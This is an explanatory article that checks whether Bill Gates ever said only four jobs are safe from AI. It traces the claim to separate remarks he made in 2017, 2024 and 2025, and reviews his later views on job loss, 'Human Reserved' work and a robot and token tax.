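# Bill Gates and the claim that only four jobs are safe from AI

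## What was reported in July 2026?

In early July 2026, news sites reported that Bill Gates, co-founder of the software company Microsoft, expected artificial intelligence (AI) to take over most human work and regarded only four jobs as safe from it: programmer, biologist, energy expert and professional athlete. The attribution is doubtful because the sites named no occasion on which Gates listed the four together. Journalists seem to have assembled the list from separate remarks, one of them from a television talk show in February 2025. The sites presented it to readers as a guide to their own job prospects, and its four entries are a fair way to test what it could mean for any job to be safe.

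*Bill Gates says only four jobs are safe from AI*, an article on the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, made a weaker claim in its text than in its headline. The text said Gates had "recently suggested" that AI would eventually automate most jobs and leave "only a handful of careers", "including" the four, as relatively safe. The word "including" leaves room for other careers, and "relatively safe" is a weaker claim than "safe". The article didn't date the remark, name an interview or quote Gates. Most of it covered seven older Gates predictions that had aged badly.

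The Taiwanese site TechNews ran the story on 2 July under the byline of Unwire HK. Its headline, *比爾·蓋茲預言十年內 AI 取代大部分工作，只有四種職業留下* (2026), translates roughly as "Bill Gates predicts AI will replace most work within ten years, with only four occupations left". TechNews reported that Gates had "recently" said on *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, an American talk show, that within ten years people would no longer be necessary for most things. It also reported that he had "earlier" picked out programmers, biologists and energy workers, though the summary of the story does not say when or where. But the talk show appearance was by then more than sixteen months old. OECD's *Bill Gates warns AI could replace most jobs* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, covers the same appearance and dates from 18 February 2025.

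The claim was still circulating in the autumn. On 30 October, the Swiss newspaper Blick published Bossel (2026), *Programmierung, Biologie, Energie und Sport*, which reported that Gates considered programming, biology, energy and sport especially resistant to automation. The headline used a stronger word, calling people "irreplaceable" in these fields. The article cited the Fallon show, without a date, for sport and gave no source for the other three fields. Blick had taken the piece from blic.rs, a Serbian news site with the same owner. Thirty-nine minutes after Blick's article appeared that afternoon, the Norwegian site ABC Nyheter published a conflicting account, Hole (2026), *Ingen jobber er trygge* ("No jobs are safe"). It reported that Gates doubts people can escape into safe occupations at all and thinks that even work built on human contact carries no guarantee.

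The list sounded credible partly because of Gates's background. Born in 1955, he was Microsoft's chief executive during its rise, moved to full-time philanthropy in 2008 and left the company's board in 2020. Three of the four jobs are in fields where he has worked or put money: software at Microsoft, biology through the health programmes of the Gates Foundation, and energy through Breakthrough Energy, which he founded. The causes he funds stand to gain from AI, which he thinks could dramatically improve health and scientific research (The National, 2026). His fortune comes from Microsoft, which is competing hard to sell AI to corporate customers. In *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates conceded that his wealth and his past as an aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger,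 but argued that he no longer has the profit motive of somebody running a company. If the money biases him, it would probably lead him to overstate what AI can do, which would affect the "most jobs" half of the claim more than the four exceptions.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

News stories about AI and work mostly count jobs, but an AI system takes over tasks, or single pieces of work, at least at first. A job is a set of tasks that one person does for pay.

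Researchers use "exposure" to mean the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. For example, a receptionist at a dental practice books appointments, sends reminders, fills in insurance claims, greets patients, and handles problems in the waiting room, such as a double booking or a crying child. If AI could do or greatly speed up the first three tasks, but the last two still needed a person in the room, her job's exposure would be three out of five, or 60 percent. An analyst who weighted the tasks by time would get 80 percent if the first three filled 32 hours of her 40-hour week.

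The receptionist can't tell from either number whether she will have a job next year. A small practice may keep her on and use her freed hours for work it never had time for, such as calling patients who have missed a check-up. Economists call this augmentation, meaning that the worker stays in the job and uses AI to produce more or better work. Suppose instead that a large clinic has five such receptionists, and that AI takes over the exposed tasks and leaves each of them with eight hours of work a week. That adds up to 40 hours, a full week for one person, so the clinic may let the other four go. This is displacement, the loss of paid work to a machine. The exposure is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on how much other useful work there is for the receptionists and what the employer decides.

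That decision depends partly on price. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's extracts from his August essay on AI, Gates (2026) gives the example of a worker on $20 an hour who loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. He also describes how augmentation can turn into displacement. While a system makes mistakes, somebody has to check its output, which is itself a job. Once it makes almost none, it can run without supervision, and the employer has a strong financial reason to let it.

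Popular articles often confuse exposure to AI with displacement by it. Nair, writing for the British site LADbible, reproduced a Microsoft Research table of how far various occupations overlap with what AI chatbots do: 98 percent for interpreters and translators, 91 percent for historians, and 81 percent for journalists. Next to a story about which jobs will survive, such figures look like a list of jobs that will be lost. Kiran Tomlinson, a senior researcher at Microsoft, had told Sky News that the study was about which occupations can use chatbots productively and did not show AI taking or replacing jobs. A score of 98 percent is compatible with a translator being out of work in two years or translating three times as much.

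After discussing the four safe fields, Bossel's article turned to Microsoft's plan to offer voluntary severance to about 60,000 of its more than 220,000 employees. It presented the plan as a sign of how strongly AI is already changing work, but the only aim it reported was greater efficiency. That does not show that AI is displacing workers. It would be displacement if AI took over the work of those who leave, but their colleagues may do that work instead, or Microsoft may simply stop doing it.

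### Three meanings of "safe"

The simplest reason to call a job safe is that AI cannot do the work. The press gave reasons of this kind for three of the four jobs, mostly in versions of the story from before July 2026. eWeek's *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Many Doctors, Teachers Within 10 Years*, from March 2025, said that AI could generate code but people were still needed to solve problems and find bugs, and that AI could assist biologists but could not form new scientific hypotheses. Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates just predicted the death of every job thanks to AI* said that energy was "apparently" too complex to automate fully, and expressed puzzlement that biologists were the only scientists on the list. These reasons depend on what AI can do at a given moment, so they can be checked, and they no longer hold once a system can do the work.

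A job can also be safe when AI does a large part of the work, provided that demand for the people who do the rest holds up. Suppose a software firm's customers buy 100 programs a year and each takes a programmer ten days, for a total of 1,000 days. AI cuts the time to five days, and the price falls by half. If customers still buy 100 programs, the firm needs only 500 days of programming and half its programmers. If the lower price leads them to buy 200, the firm needs the same 1,000 days as before. If they buy 300, it needs 1,500 days and has to hire. The outcome depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price, which economists measure as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Higher demand protects jobs only as long as each extra program still takes some human time. Once AI can produce the whole program alone,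 extra orders may create no work for programmers.

The reports only hint at this second reason for programmers. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, said programmers were still needed because somebody must build, supervise and adapt the AI systems that are transforming other industries. On that view, the spread of AI creates work for programmers even as it takes some away. The newspaper's reason for energy experts was that a changing climate brings unpredictable needs. That could also be a point about demand, or it could be another way of saying the work is too hard for a machine.

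Athletes are on the list because people want to watch humans play, whether or not a machine could do it better. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"* quoted Gates telling Fallon, "We won't want to watch computers play baseball." A pitching machine that threw harder than any human would not replace pitchers, because the crowd has paid to see a person pitch.

Gates has since named work of this kind "Human Reserved". Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) defined the term as jobs or tasks that society leaves to people even though AI or robots could perform them. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, explained that the comparison is with a nature reserve, land that we could build on but choose not to. One of Gates's examples is telling a patient about an incurable disease, which he thinks a robot could technically do but should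 not.

Customers' tastes protect some human work, but other work would need a government to step in. Spectators protect baseball players by buying tickets, so no law has to forbid robot teams. A hospital that could save money by having a machine deliver bad news might well do so unless a rule or its patients' anger stopped it.

The word "safe" in the headline covers a guess about technology, a half-stated guess about markets and a remark about what people like to watch, so one of the four jobs could stop being safe while the others remained so. If an AI system could write and repair large programs without help, the main reason for listing programmers would be gone, but the case for baseball players would be unaffected. Athletes' jobs would be at risk if the public grew bored with human sport, which would have no bearing on biologists.

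It also leaves out how long the safety is supposed to last. Somebody who turns 18 in 2026 and wants to become a biologist may not finish a doctorate until the mid-2030s, and could then work into the 2070s. A 60-year-old programmer may need only another five or six years of paid work. Five years of safety would be nearly enough for the programmer but little use to the student, who would still be in training when it ended. The first kind of safety is the least likely to last through a long career, because it depends on machines not getting better at what the worker does. Safety that depends on demand can last longer, as long as some part of the work still needs a person, and a preference for human athletes could in principle last forever. eWeek wrote in March 2025 that its three professions were safe "at least for now", but neither Tom's Guide in July 2026 nor Blick in October said how long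 the four would be safe.

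## Did Gates say that only four jobs are safe?

There is no good evidence that he did. No known recording, transcript or quotation has Gates naming the four jobs together or saying that all others are at risk. He did say in June 2024 that the world would still need software engineers, and in February 2025 that nobody would want to watch computers play baseball. No journalist seems to have quoted him directly on whether AI will spare biologists or energy experts. Those two jobs probably come from career advice he gave in 2017, when he recommended energy and the biosciences to new graduates for reasons unrelated to automation.

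| Job | What Gates said | Where and when | What the press made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | "We still need those software engineers" | Nikhil Kamath's podcast, June 2024 | Software engineers' jobs are safe |
| Programmer | People should still learn to code, as they learn to multiply | Interview with Axios, 3 February 2025 | AI needs human coders to correct its errors |
| Biologist | Biotech is moving "faster than ever"; the biosciences are a promising field | Speech at Columbia University, early 2017; tweets, 15 May 2017 | AI lacks the creativity for biological discovery |
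| Energy expert | Demand is growing for "reliable, cheap, and clean" energy; energy is a promising field | Speech at Columbia University, early 2017; tweets, 15 May 2017 | Energy is too complex to automate fully |
| Professional athlete | "We won't want to watch computers play baseball" | *The Tonight Show*, 4 February 2025 | Athletes are a fourth safe profession |

### Programmers

The best evidence for any of the four jobs is a fairly strong forecast Gates made about software engineers in June 2024. He was the guest on the first episode of *People by WTF*, a podcast by Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian brokerage Zerodha. NDTV's *Bill Gates On AI's Impact On Software Engineers* (2024) reported that he called fears of AI replacing software engineers "alarmist". "We still need those software engineers," he told Kamath, adding that "we are not going to stop needing them."

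The full headline of *Don't worry software engineers*, on the technology site The Stack, adds "Bill Gates says your job is safe". The article's summary quoted Gates as expecting "so much extra productivity" that it would surprise people. The Observer (2024) quoted the same sentence from Gates's podcast interview with Kamath, so that interview must be the source. A screenshot that The Stack used has a file name dated 17 June 2024, two days after the Indian magazine Business Today covered the episode.

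The headline left out Gates's doubts. Business Today's *'It will make jobs…'* (2024) reported that he thought AI might one day be able to replace all jobs, though probably not within two decades, but added, "Although I am not sure of that." According to the Observer, he couldn't "guarantee" the estimate because OpenAI's GPT-4 had already surprised him with how well it read and wrote. He also told Kamath that the technology's potential would be incredible "if we knew that all it did was make jobs more productive", which suggests he wasn't sure its effects would stop there. The twenty-year estimate was about the replacement of all jobs, so it didn't imply that programmers were especially safe.

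Some later stories about safe jobs relied on a different interview, which gives them much less support. Axios published it as *Bill Gates says coding matters, even in an AI world* on 3 February 2025, the day before Gates published his memoir, *Source Code*. The interview was about whether people should still learn to code now that computers do it well. Gates compared this to asking whether anyone should learn to multiply. He argued that people come to understand numbers by working with them, even if they later leave some of the calculations to a machine.

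That is advice about education. It would be discouraging as a forecast about jobs, because children still learn to multiply but hardly any employer pays people to do it by hand. Gates also allowed that the advice could fail, telling Axios that if AI ever became "infinitely smart", it would be "utterly confusing what you should do".

Two technology sites used Axios' interview with Gates as evidence that programmers were safe. Gates had told Axios that knowing how AI works inside helps people understand why it is sometimes brilliant and sometimes "so crazy stupid". Tom's Guide took this to mean that coders would have to judge whether an AI system was working properly. It then reported that Gates "added" that human coders were essential for correcting errors and refining algorithms. Windows Central's *Bill Gates claims three professions will remain indispensable (for now)* made the same claim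 in almost the same words and credited Axios. Axios' article contains no such remark. Gates may have said more than Axios printed, but neither site could have learned it from the article.

In mid-2025, Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans for most things* reported that Gates had made a bolder claim to the radio station France Inter, that programming would remain "a 100% human profession" even a hundred years from now. The headline exaggerated this to "centuries later". Windows Central took the story from a site called El Cabildo and did not quote a complete sentence of Gates's from the broadcast. The article is weak evidence that he made a remark so different from his cautious comments to Kamath, and in 2026 he said nearly the opposite.

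### Athletes

The athletes come from a single example Gates gave on *The Tonight Show* the day the memoir came out. According to TheWrap's *Bill Gates Predicts We Won't Need Humans 'For Most Things'*, the host, Jimmy Fallon, asked, "Will we need humans?" and Gates replied, "Not for most things." Laptop Mag quoted him further as saying, "Well, we'll decide," and, after mentioning baseball, concluding that "there'll be some things that we reserve for ourselves". By contrast, he expected making things, moving things and growing food to become "basically solved problems".

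Gates used baseball as an example of something people might choose to reserve for themselves. He didn't say what else they might reserve, and he didn't mention athletes' pay or how many athletes would have work. The idea is close to the "Human Reserved" jobs that Axios reported on in August 2026.

The other three jobs don't appear in the published extracts from the show either. In the clip in *Bill Gates*, an entry in Grabien's archive of broadcast excerpts, Gates predicted that great medical advice and tutoring will become free over the next decade. He also asked whether people should work only two or three days a week. According to TheWrap, he talked about wiping out polio and making green products cheaper than dirty ones, but he was discussing causes he supports, not advising anyone to become a biologist or an energy expert.

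The July 2026 stories presented an old remark as new. Their quotes from Gates about baseball and about humans not being needed match the show's February 2025 broadcast, and no report has surfaced of him returning in 2026.

### Biologists and energy experts

News reports disagree about where Gates supposedly called biologists and energy experts safe. Singh, in *Will AI take over jobs?*, wrote in the Indian newspaper Business Standard that he did so on *The Tonight Show*. Loreto (2025), in *Bill Gates predicts three careers that AI won't replace*, wrote in the magazine Hola that he made the prediction in a chat with The Indian Express, but took the list from the Spanish sports site Marca. Other writers credited Gates's blog. Deccan Herald's *Coding, energy, and biology jobs to survive AI revolution, predicts Bill Gates* mentioned a conversation with the Harvard professor Arthur Brooks, but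 linked it only to Gates's phrase "free intelligence" and took the reasons for the three jobs from an Economic Times report.

These writers only paraphrase Gates. If he had given an interview on the subject, at least one of them would probably have quoted a sentence from it about biology or energy.

His advice to graduates in 2017 offers a better explanation. The World Economic Forum's *What does Bill Gates think are the most promising professions for graduates?* (2017) summarised a speech he gave at Columbia University early that year. Gates called AI's potential "phenomenal" and said that anything connected with it would be "an exciting lifetime career". He saw growing demand for people who could develop clean, cheap and reliable energy. He also said biotech needed new ideas for vaccines and for fighting diseases such as cancer and obesity. The financial press soon turned the fields he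 praised into a list of jobs, as in Fortune's *Bill Gates Says These Are the Jobs He Would Drop Out of College for* (2017), published on 28 January.

Gates repeated the advice on 15 May in a series of 14 tweets. In one that NDTV reproduced, he called AI, energy and the biosciences "promising fields where you can make a huge impact" and said they were what he would choose if he were starting out today. In an essay for the news site Mic, quoted by the American magazine GOOD, he explained that AI would make people "more productive and creative", that clean and affordable energy would help to fight poverty and climate change, and that the biosciences would help people live longer and healthier lives. The Nigerian site BellaNaija reprinted the essay in *"Dear Class of 2017…" Bill Gates Has a Message for You* and introduced the three as disciplines that would help shape the future.

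All these reasons concern the good a graduate could do. Gates came closest to promising lasting work when he used the phrase "lifetime career" about AI. This was more than five years before ChatGPT was released, so he can't have been judging which professions would withstand systems like it.

The Argentine business newspaper El Cronista published an article whose title translates roughly as "Bill Gates predicts the only three jobs that AI will not replace". The article cites the Mic essay as its source and lists AI, energy and the biosciences with Gates's reasons from 2017. The newspaper itself added the idea that these fields would survive AI. The article refers to Gates's use of AI throughout 2023, which suggests that it appeared in 2024, before the English-language stories about three safe jobs.

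Other Argentine articles show how "AI" could have become "programmer". In a second piece, El Cronista listed the fields as AI, energy and biology but reported that Gates had announced they would survive. La Voz, a newspaper in Córdoba, replaced AI with jobs designing and programming AI tools. A third El Cronista article, on what to study in 2025, said Gates had written on his blog that he would choose programming, biology or energy if he were picking a career now. This is nearly the same as his 2017 tweet, with programming in place of AI. The article also put quotation marks around a remark that AI still needs people to guide and correct the code it writes, but didn't identify the blog post.

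The biologists and energy experts probably came from the advice in Gates's 2017 essay. El Cronista cited the essay for a list of jobs that AI would not replace, and the later list differs in only one field. These articles can't prove the connection, because it isn't clear in what order they appeared or whether the English-speaking journalists had read them. A writer could also have guessed energy and biology without the essay, since they are two of Gates's best-known interests.

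### From three jobs to four

The list of three jobs spread through the English-language press in late March 2025. UNILAD Tech, a sister site of LADbible, and Tom's Guide both ran it. The Tom's Guide reporter was openly unsure of it, using the word "apparently" once for each profession when writing that Gates believed humans were essential to coding and said the same of biologists and energy experts.

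Other writers showed no such doubt. On 27 March Singh wrote that Gates had "identified three key fields" on Fallon's show. The same day Deccan Herald wrote "Gates stated", although further down the page it was plainly summarising another newspaper. *Bill Gates says only 3 jobs will be safe from AI*, on the design site Creative Bloq, came closer to the truth by attributing the list to "two different interviews", but it named neither.

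The wording of the articles suggests that the outlets copied an unsourced paraphrase from each other or from a common source, in which case all five are no better evidence than the first. Singh, Deccan Herald and eWeek all wrote that the energy industry would still need people for "crisis management", and none of them put the phrase in quotation marks as Gates's. Tom's Guide and Windows Central used the same line about coders who correct errors and refine algorithms.

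Most of these early stories kept the qualification that the jobs were safe only for the time being. Windows Central put "(for now)" in its headline, and Singh wrote "at least for now". Creative Bloq included "for now" in its text, but its headline used "only" and left out "for now". A year later, LADbible's *Bill Gates says just three jobs will survive AI takeover* (2026), published on 17 March, had no time limit in its headline.

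Athletes were already on the list by then, though few outlets had noticed. In the version of her Hola article dated 22 May 2025, Loreto discussed the three careers, asked whether any other jobs were safe, and answered with the baseball remark. She wrote that athletes "might also be safe". All four jobs therefore appeared in one article more than a year before the July 2026 headlines.

The fourth job became news during the men's football World Cup in the summer of 2026. In *Bill Gates says AI may replace a lot of jobs*, an article for Windows Central, Okemwa wrote that Gates "may have just identified a fourth profession" and credited LADbible Group for the baseball remark. The article gave no date for the Fallon interview. But Okemwa had also written Windows Central's 2025 article on the three professions, which mentioned the same remark as a joke, separately from the list of safe jobs. Gates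 had said nothing new in between. The 2026 headline went further than the joke by stating that AI "will never replace athletes".

In July Tom's Guide described the four-job version as Gates's "latest warning". Its own reporter had earlier attached "apparently" to each of the three original jobs, but the site now dropped the word, so readers couldn't tell that it had once been unsure whether Gates said any of it.

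### The word "only"

"Only" is the least defensible word in the headline, because Gates has not ruled out all other jobs in any remark that the press quoted. On Fallon's show, he expected machines to take over making things, moving things and growing food, which covers much factory, transport and farm work. He also expected good medical advice and tutoring to become free. But he didn't mention nurses, judges, actors or hairdressers, and his phrase "some things that we reserve for ourselves" could include any of their jobs.

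In the remarks behind the other three jobs, Gates didn't rule anyone out either. He was responding to a fear about software engineers when he told Kamath that we would still need them. Recommending three fields to the class of 2017 didn't mean he was advising against the rest.

The word "only" first appeared in headlines. El Cronista wrote of the "only" three jobs, apparently in 2024, and Creative Bloq did the same in 2025. When journalists added athletes, they raised the number to four and kept the "only", although adding a fourth job showed that the list of three had been incomplete. In July 2026, journalists could have written an accurate headline by reporting that Gates said in early 2025 that AI would do most things, and gave baseball as an example of what people would keep for themselves.

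## What does Gates now say about jobs and AI?

Gates now expects AI to eliminate many jobs for good, with software engineering among the first fields affected. The business newsletter Tech Brew reported from his August 2026 interviews that he expects AI to affect every job, because people will eventually be "vastly inferior to the AI doing the job". He still wants society to deliberately reserve some work for people, such as childcare and teaching, but he doesn't claim that machines will never be able to do it.

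### How his view changed

In a CNN interview in the summer of 2025, Gates was still unsure about programmers. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AI could already replace some human work but could not yet handle "the most complex coding tasks". He said people in the field disagreed about when it would, with some expecting it in a year or two and others in about ten years. That remark does not fit well with the claim, reported by Windows Central at about the same time, that programming would remain a human profession for a century.

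In a September 2026 interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, Gates said he changed his mind about AI's coding ability at the end of 2025, when the Claude models made by the AI company Anthropic became extremely good at it. He judged them to be as good as he was. Кляйн (2026), *Просто безумие* ("Simply madness"), is a Russian translation of the interview. Gates called programming his strongest skill and said that learning to write code had obsessed him from age 13 to 24. Those years ended around 1980, so his comparison can't show how Claude measures up to an engineer working on a large modern system. It helps explain why he became so much more worried, though, since programming was the human skill he felt best able to judge.

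According to Fortune (2026), Gates warned in a January 2026 letter that society had not done enough to prepare for AI. He compared the danger of terrorism, not unemployment, to the Covid pandemic. He thought a non-government group using open-source AI to design a biological weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

By the summer he was putting jobs first among three main risks from AI, which he set out in a long essay on his website on 26 August, Gates (2026), *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he wrote it then because AI had recently improved far more than he expected, and because AI companies had continued at full speed past milestones that they once said would call for more caution. Gates also claimed, without corroboration, that technology executives who understood the systems were "very worried" in private but kept quiet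 because they were trying to raise money.

### The argument of the essay

Gates bases his case on a difference between AI and earlier machines. When American farms needed fewer workers, Americans moved over several generations to office work, which required human thought. In a passage quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026), he wrote that "AI for the first time can replace and even exceed human cognition". If that is right, AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers used to move to.

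Gates gave an example from his own life on a GeekWire podcast. He joked that he used to email his questions to "Claude-like people", who took a long time to answer and didn't know about every topic. Now he can ask the AI at three in the morning. Nobody necessarily lost a job because of this, but Gates has stopped asking people for answers he used to need from them.

In his *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the August text, Gates responds to the objection that AI still makes mistakes. He concedes that not long ago the models couldn't solve a simple Sudoku puzzle or count the letter R in "strawberry", but he thinks researchers are fixing the problem quickly by building models that check their own work. Reliability matters so much to his argument because a system that hardly ever errs no longer needs a person to supervise it.

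He also expects the change to come much faster than earlier ones, because people already own the phones and computers on which AI runs and can use it by typing or talking in ordinary language. Redmond Channel Partner reported that he thinks AI could transform law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing within about a decade. The speed he expects may be the weakest part of his argument. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. But before AI can take over a job in a hospital, the hospital has to connect it to patients' records, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable when it goes wrong, and the phones its staff already own don't make those tasks much easier.

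Competition could still push employers to move quickly. Suppose one insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI and uses the savings to cut prices. Its rivals must then find similar savings or lose customers. In the essay extracts published by Il Foglio, Gates adds that start-ups will adopt the technology if established companies hold back. Employers who would prefer to keep their staff may therefore feel unable to.

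In the essay, Gates expects sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first affected. He thinks AI will then move on to tasks that still need trained workers, such as assessing loan applications, analysing data and deciding which patients need care most urgently. He expects physical work to be affected later because robots are less advanced than AI, but he thinks "smart" robots will start competing with people at some tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He thinks many Americans underestimate these robots because much of the best work on them is happening in China.

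These claims explain why Gates thinks displaced workers will have trouble finding other work. An accounts clerk who loses her job to a bot might once have retrained in customer support or as a paralegal, but Gates expects AI to take over much of that work too. Hotels might hire her for a few years, until robots can do some of the tasks. Gates does expect AI to create jobs, but he thinks most will require skills that take many years to learn, which is little help to someone who needs income right away.

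Gates compares job losses from AI with those of the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached roughly 25 percent in 1933. It stayed in double figures for much of the following decade, then fell as demand and investment came back. He argues that the jobs lost to AI will not return when the economy recovers, because employers will have a cheaper way to get the work done. He doesn't predict that AI will push unemployment as high as it was in 1933.

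Gates sees only modest damage to white-collar work so far. His evidence is that employment has fallen significantly among young workers in the most vulnerable jobs, but not among their older colleagues. He predicts that large losses will come later.

Gates expects a smaller net loss of jobs in software engineering than in other fields, because cheaper software should raise demand for it, "as long as some tasks, such as design, are better done by humans". In June 2024 he told Nikhil Kamath that fears about software engineers being replaced were "alarmist". He still sees work for them, but he now expects their numbers to fall. Humans may not remain better at design, and elsewhere in the same essay he writes that AI will soon be substantially better than humans at many tasks.

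Gates offers biologists and energy experts even less reassurance. The essay describes researchers who work on cancer treatments or nuclear energy as people who can use AI to search the scientific literature and choose promising experiments. Gates expects this to speed up innovation and help small companies compete with rivals that have far larger research budgets. In this passage he discusses the speed of research, not how many researchers the world will employ.

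### The Klein interview and the letter to Congress

Klein published his interview with Gates on 29 September and said in his introduction that the essay differed sharply from what he had previously read by Gates. The episode description, in Klein (2026), *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I*, lists mass job loss, catastrophic cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the things Gates expects unless the government acts.

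Gates also conceded to Klein that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The most dangerous thing'*, an article on the technology site The Next Web. This is compatible with his forecast, because a company may hire people to build data centres and install AI systems for several years before those systems are reliable enough to replace its office staff. But it means that his case depends on what he expects the technology to do next, not on total employment today. A reader who doubts that AI will keep improving therefore has much less reason to accept his conclusion about jobs.

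On 4 December Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which urged the incoming US Congress to make AI its highest priority. He called the comparison of AI with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". He predicted that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks (in August he had written "many tasks"), with no limit to how much further it could improve.

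Gates's wording on jobs has become slightly milder. In August he wrote, "Many jobs will disappear forever." In December this became "Many jobs will disappear, some permanently," according to *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) in Newsweek. He acknowledged that the effect was still relatively small but told lawmakers that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late". He asked them to fund the tracking of job losses caused by AI, retraining for displaced workers and large support programmes. He cited as precedents the federal government's employment of millions during the Depression, its spending on veterans' education after the Second World War and its response to Covid.

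The letter gave more detail than the August essay about what the American government should do. Its proposals, which Fried (2026) listed for Axios in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, included changing tax law to favour human employment and considering whether to reserve certain jobs for people. Both ideas come from the August essay.

### Human Reserved

Gates uses the term "Human Reserved" for work that society would keep for people. The idea came partly from his father's last years. Professional carers looked after his father around the clock before he died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. They could often tell when he was hungry or needed something else, even when he could no longer express it. "Something in the care they gave my dad was irreplaceably human," Gates wrote in the essay, as quoted by Redmond Channel Partner. He added that no robot could or should have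 done it.

Gates's proposal depends only on whether robots should do a job, not on whether they could. As long as robots can't provide good care, families will keep hiring people even without a rule requiring it.

Gates gives two reasons for reserving some work for people. One is that human contact has value in itself, as when a doctor tells a patient about an incurable illness. The other is economic, because letting machines take over some work would displace many people who can't easily change jobs, such as a 55-year-old who has spent his whole career in construction. Gates doesn't think anyone can tell such a worker to take a job in elder care and expect him to find it fulfilling.

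How long a job would be protected seems to depend on the reason for protecting it. Gates told Axios that some protection would be permanent, meaning "forever this job is done by humans," and some would be temporary, for workers who can't realistically start again, such as factory workers nearing the end of their careers. He also suggests phasing AI into some occupations over years or decades.

If robots begin to compete on building sites by the end of the decade, as Gates expects, the construction worker will still be under 60. A ten-year ban on robots in his trade would protect him until retirement. It would do much less for a 20-year-old apprentice, who would be 30 when the ban ended and would have spent those years learning work that machines were about to take over. A government might have to protect existing workers while discouraging new ones from entering the trade.

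In some fields, Gates wants people and machines to share the work. He told Axios that "you wouldn't want to completely ban" AI in education and health care. A teacher could use AI to see which pupils were struggling while staying in charge of the class. The law would protect her position without reserving every task for her. But if AI let each teacher handle twice as many pupils, a school could still cut half of its teaching posts, even if the law required a human in charge.

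The examples he has given so far are a mixed group:

| Work | Why or how Gates would reserve it | Where he raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient about an incurable disease | A robot could do it but shouldn't | August essay |
| Care of the kind his father received | The care was "irreplaceably human" | August essay |
| Childcare and jury service | People are clearly better suited to them | Interview with Axios |
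| Manufacturing and construction | Temporarily, for workers who can't easily change careers | Interview with Axios; August essay |
| Education and mental health care | A person stays in charge and uses AI | August essay |
| Teaching | Congress should consider reserving it | December letter |

The table includes none of the four jobs in the July headlines. Professional sport would fit the idea well, as his baseball remark suggests. Programming, biology and energy research are harder to fit in, because a customer who needs working software or a new drug may not care whether a person made it. The case for reserving such work would therefore have to be economic.

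Gates has tried to estimate how much employment this approach could save. He told Axios that in "a very extreme form" he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first, and added, "But that's as high as I can get." He found even that figure harder to reach than he had expected. The article describes no method behind the estimate. No rule would protect the other 60 percent of jobs, but they wouldn't necessarily disappear. The reserved share would fall over time, because some of the protection would be temporary.

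### The token and robot tax

Human Reserved would keep machines out of certain jobs. For other jobs, Gates wants to make replacing people less profitable by taxing robots and AI tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token, so they already count the tokens that would be taxed.

Gates has wanted a robot tax since at least February 2017, around the time he was recommending energy and the biosciences to graduates. He told the news site Quartz that month that a robot should be taxed at a similar level to the worker it replaces. Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, reported his example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. His 2026 version also covers tokens, which extends the idea from factory machines to software that does office work.

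Gates writes that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense. Fortune (2026) quoted the same passage in its report on the tax.

An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages towards the public pension and health insurance systems. On a salary of $50,000, that comes to $3,825 a year. A company that gives the work to a robot doesn't pay this tax.

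A company can deduct wages from its taxable profit as well as the price of a robot. Suppose a robot costs $250,000 and lasts five years, and a worker would earn $50,000 a year over the same period. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, either deduction saves the company $52,500 in tax. But the company can take the whole deduction for the robot in the first year, while the worker's wages save it $10,500 a year. Getting the tax relief early is a real advantage if the company borrows the money for the robot and repays it gradually. If it pays the full price at the start, it gets the relief early only because it spent the money early. The payroll tax is therefore the clearer part of the bias that Gates describes.

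Removing that bias would not save many jobs if the machine were much cheaper. In his example of the $20-an-hour worker and the $10-an-hour robot, the worker costs $40,000 in wages and $3,060 in payroll tax over a 2,000-hour year, and the robot costs $20,000. If the government taxed the robot the same $3,060, the employer would still save $20,000. The tax would have to be $23,060, more than the robot costs, to cancel the saving. Gates claims only that a tax would slow the shift away from human labour "a little".

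The tax on machines is also meant to raise money. In the Il Foglio extracts, Gates warns that people will work fewer hours and pay less income tax just as more of them need retraining and support. The tax would replace part of that lost revenue even if it saved no jobs. The two aims partly conflict, because a tax high enough to stop companies from buying robots would raise little money.

He also wants the tax to exempt purely beneficial uses of AI, such as those that make medicine and education cheaper. That would be difficult because a token costs the same to process whether the model is helping to diagnose a stroke or doing the work of a clerk who was laid off. Tax officials would have to know what each customer was using the model for, and one hospital might be using it for both, perhaps under a single contract.

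Gates acknowledges that all of this would be hard to pass. He told Axios that his proposed tax reform was bigger than any he had lived through, and that he had never known American politics to be so polarised.

### Objections to the proposals

Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in GeekWire that Gates was right about the problem but mostly wrong about how to solve it. Etzioni accepted that young workers would lose jobs first, and that taxes on wages pay for the safety net even as AI erodes those wages.

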